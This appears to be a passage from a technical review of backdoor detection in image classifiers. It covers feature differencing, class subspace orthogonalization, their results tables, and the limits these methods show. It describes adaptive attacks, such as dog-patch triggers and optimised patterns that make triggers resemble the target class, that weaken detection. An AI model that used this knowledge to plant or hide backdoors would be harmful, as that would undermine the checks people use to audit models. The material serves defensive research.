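The method compares pictures inside the network, at a late layer whose outputs are a set of feature maps, each showing where in the picture some feature occurs. It looks for the smallest set of maps that, when exchanged between two pictures, also exchanges their labels. Let g be the part of the network up to that layer, h the rest, x a picture of source class V, and y a picture of target class T. The mask M has one entry per feature map, 1 for "exchange" and 0 for "keep". It must satisfy

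h(M · g(x) + (1 − M) · g(y)) = V

h((1 − M) · g(x) + M · g(y)) = T

with as few ones as possible. In the first line, y receives the selected features of x and becomes a V. In the second, x receives those of y and becomes a T. The practical version allows entries between 0 and 1 so that gradient methods can find the mask, and it fits one mask to many pairs of pictures.

Liu and colleagues compute two masks for every trigger that a scanner finds. M₁ separates clean source pictures from clean target pictures. M₂ separates clean source pictures from the same pictures with the trigger added. They call the trigger natural if

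Σ min(M₁, M₂) > 0.8 × min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂)

which means that the overlap makes up more than 80 per cent of the smaller mask. Suppose M₁ is (1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.2). A trigger with the mask (0.9, 0.7, 0, 0, 0) lies wholly inside it and counts as natural. A trigger with the mask (0.1, 0, 1, 0.9, 0) has an overlap of only 0.1 out of 2.0, so it counts as inserted. If the masks overlap too little, a second test checks whether each can do the other's job, and a trigger that passes this test also counts as natural.

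The exchange has to work in both directions because a natural trigger can work by hiding the source class's features instead of adding the target's. In one clean network, masks that worked in both directions had much in common, but masks that only had to turn V into T shared a single entry, which would have made the natural trigger look inserted.

The table shows the effect on ABS for TrojAI networks with patch triggers.

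| Round | Backdoors caught, ABS | Backdoors caught, with differencing | False alarms, ABS | False alarms, with differencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 72% | 39% | 3% |
| 3 | 93% | 79% | 41% | 9% |
| 4 | 96% | 73% | 70% | 11% |

In round 2, the method dismissed 199 of 218 false alarms, a large reduction, but it also dismissed 56 of 254 correct detections, a large loss. Liu and colleagues emphasise overall accuracy, which rose from 44 to 86 per cent in round 4. But that test had 504 clean networks and only 143 backdoored ones, so the false alarm rate affects accuracy more than the rate of missed backdoors. A buyer who fears missing a backdoor more than rejecting a good network might prefer a filter that dismisses fewer detections. The method also helped Neural Cleanse in round 2, cutting its false alarms from 332 to 73 while its correct detections fell from 180 to 127.

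These results combine universal and source-specific backdoors, so they don't show how many of the lost detections were source-specific. Some of the false alarms also had causes other than similar signs. TrojAI's organisers used adversarial training in round 3 to move the classes further apart, and in round 4 they cut the number of clean pictures per class from 10–20 to 2–5, which made it easier to find patterns that happened to work on all of them.

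In principle, feature differencing can handle both attacks that defeat K-Arm's check. A coloured square is not one of the features that separate cats from dogs, even if the animals are very similar or the square works in both directions. But the method can only test the trigger that the scanner finds. If the natural cat-to-dog trigger is smaller than the attacker's, the search may return the natural one. The comparison will then correctly classify that trigger as natural and miss the backdoor.

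The method also relies on the attacker's trigger not looking like the target class. Liu and colleagues tested this with pieces of a dog picture as the trigger and "dog" as the target, training ten CIFAR-10 networks for each size. Differencing detected every network when the piece had a size of 80 or 120, eight of ten at 160 and five of ten at 200, with false alarms on 10 per cent of clean networks. They argue that the largest piece hardly counts as a backdoor, since even clean networks classified 70 per cent of pictures as dogs when it was added. That is a reasonable argument, as the piece covers a fifth of the picture. A subtler attack used an optimised pattern that resembled a third class but produced internal features like the target's. Detection fell to 75 per cent at a size of 160 and 65 per cent at 200.

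### Suppressing a class's own features

Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), introduced in December 2025 in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, discourages the trigger search from using the target class's own features, rather than evaluating the trigger after the search. Natural triggers depend on those features, so they should become larger or weaker. A backdoor trigger should still work, because the network learned to respond to it separately from those features.

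The paper motivates this with a simple linear classifier. Each class k has a list of weights w_k, and a picture with features y gets the score w_k · y. For a clean class, the weights are a weighted sum of the features of its own training pictures. For the backdoor's target, they also contain a multiple of b, the features of a poisoned picture:

w_t = Σ γ_i y_i + αb

A detector can search for the unit-length feature vector that gives each class its highest score, but a clean class with very distinctive features may score as high as the target class. CSO also requires this vector to be orthogonal to the features of all the class's training images. Every clean class then scores exactly zero, and the target class stands out because its score is the length of the part of αb outside the span of its clean images' features.

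This requires the clean pictures to leave some directions unused, which thousands of varied pictures may not do. For real networks, CSO therefore uses a softer rule and about ten clean pictures per class. It first learns a mask that selects the features the network needs to recognise the class. Then, during the search, it adds a penalty to the detector's loss when the candidate picture's features point in a similar direction to the selected ones. The penalty is an average cosine similarity, with negative values counted as zero.

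The researchers tested CSO on single-source backdoors, including versions confined with cover samples. They added CSO to Neural Cleanse, the pair detector and MMBD, a 2024 detector that needs no pictures. For each label, MMBD searches for an input that maximises the gap between that label's score and the highest score among the other labels. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 runs in which each detector found the backdoor and its target. All the attacks in the table had one source class and used cover samples. The last row gives false alarms on clean networks.

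| Trigger | Pair detector | With CSO | Neural Cleanse | With CSO | MMBD | With CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard | 90 | 100 | 42 | 54 | 0 | 66 |
| One altered pixel | 84 | 92 | 10 | 38 | 20 | 94 |
| Small faint patch | 78 | 90 | 48 | 74 | 12 | 78 |
| Small solid patch | 12 | 16 | 48 | 66 | 40 | 70 |
| None (false alarms) | 38 | 28 | 28 | 30 | 14 | 4 |

CSO improved every detection rate in the table, and MMBD's rates rose the most. With CSO, MMBD found 66 to 94 per cent of the backdoors and raised few false alarms. MMBD doesn't search class pairs, so it avoids the thousands of comparisons in which natural triggers appear. It can still respond to a source-specific backdoor, probably because it can create an input that contains both the source class's features and the trigger.

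The improvement for pair scans is less impressive. CSO reduced the pair detector's false alarms from 38 to 28 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 58 to 34 per cent on GTSRB traffic signs. If similar classes caused most of these alarms, a method that fully suppressed natural features should have removed more of them. Either the penalty only partly suppresses those features, or the alarms have other causes, such as a poorly fitting Gamma curve. With only ten clean networks, one network could account for a ten-point change.

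CSO was also weaker against some triggers that are not small patterns. Without cover samples, MMBD with CSO found 20 per cent of the single-source backdoors whose trigger warps the picture (WaNet) and 36 per cent of those whose trigger reduces its colour levels (Bpp). The researchers attribute low detection rates on WaNet mostly to their unusually light poisoning. Bpp's features also overlap heavily with the target's, which leaves CSO less signal to use. At a late layer, pictures with the Bpp trigger had a similarity of 0.63 to clean target pictures, compared with 0.73 among the clean target pictures. For the small faint patch, the figures were 0.21 and 0.52.

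The paper's adaptive attack exploits this overlap. The target was again "dog", and the trigger was an 8 by 8 pixel patch cropped at random from a dog's face and blended into the picture. Raising the blend strength from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the similarity between triggered pictures and real dog pictures from 0.40 to 0.64, close to the 0.67 among real dog pictures. MMBD with CSO still identified the backdoor in all runs up to a strength of 0.5 and in 90 per cent of runs at the highest strength.

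This is encouraging, but the trigger covered only 64 pixels. In Liu and colleagues' similar test, feature differencing had also caught every network at a trigger size of 80, and began to fail only at 160. A fair comparison would need larger pieces of dog and a source class chosen for its resemblance to the target, such as cats. The target classes in the main CSO experiments were chosen at random, so there are few deliberate tests of cases where natural and inserted triggers are hardest to tell apart.
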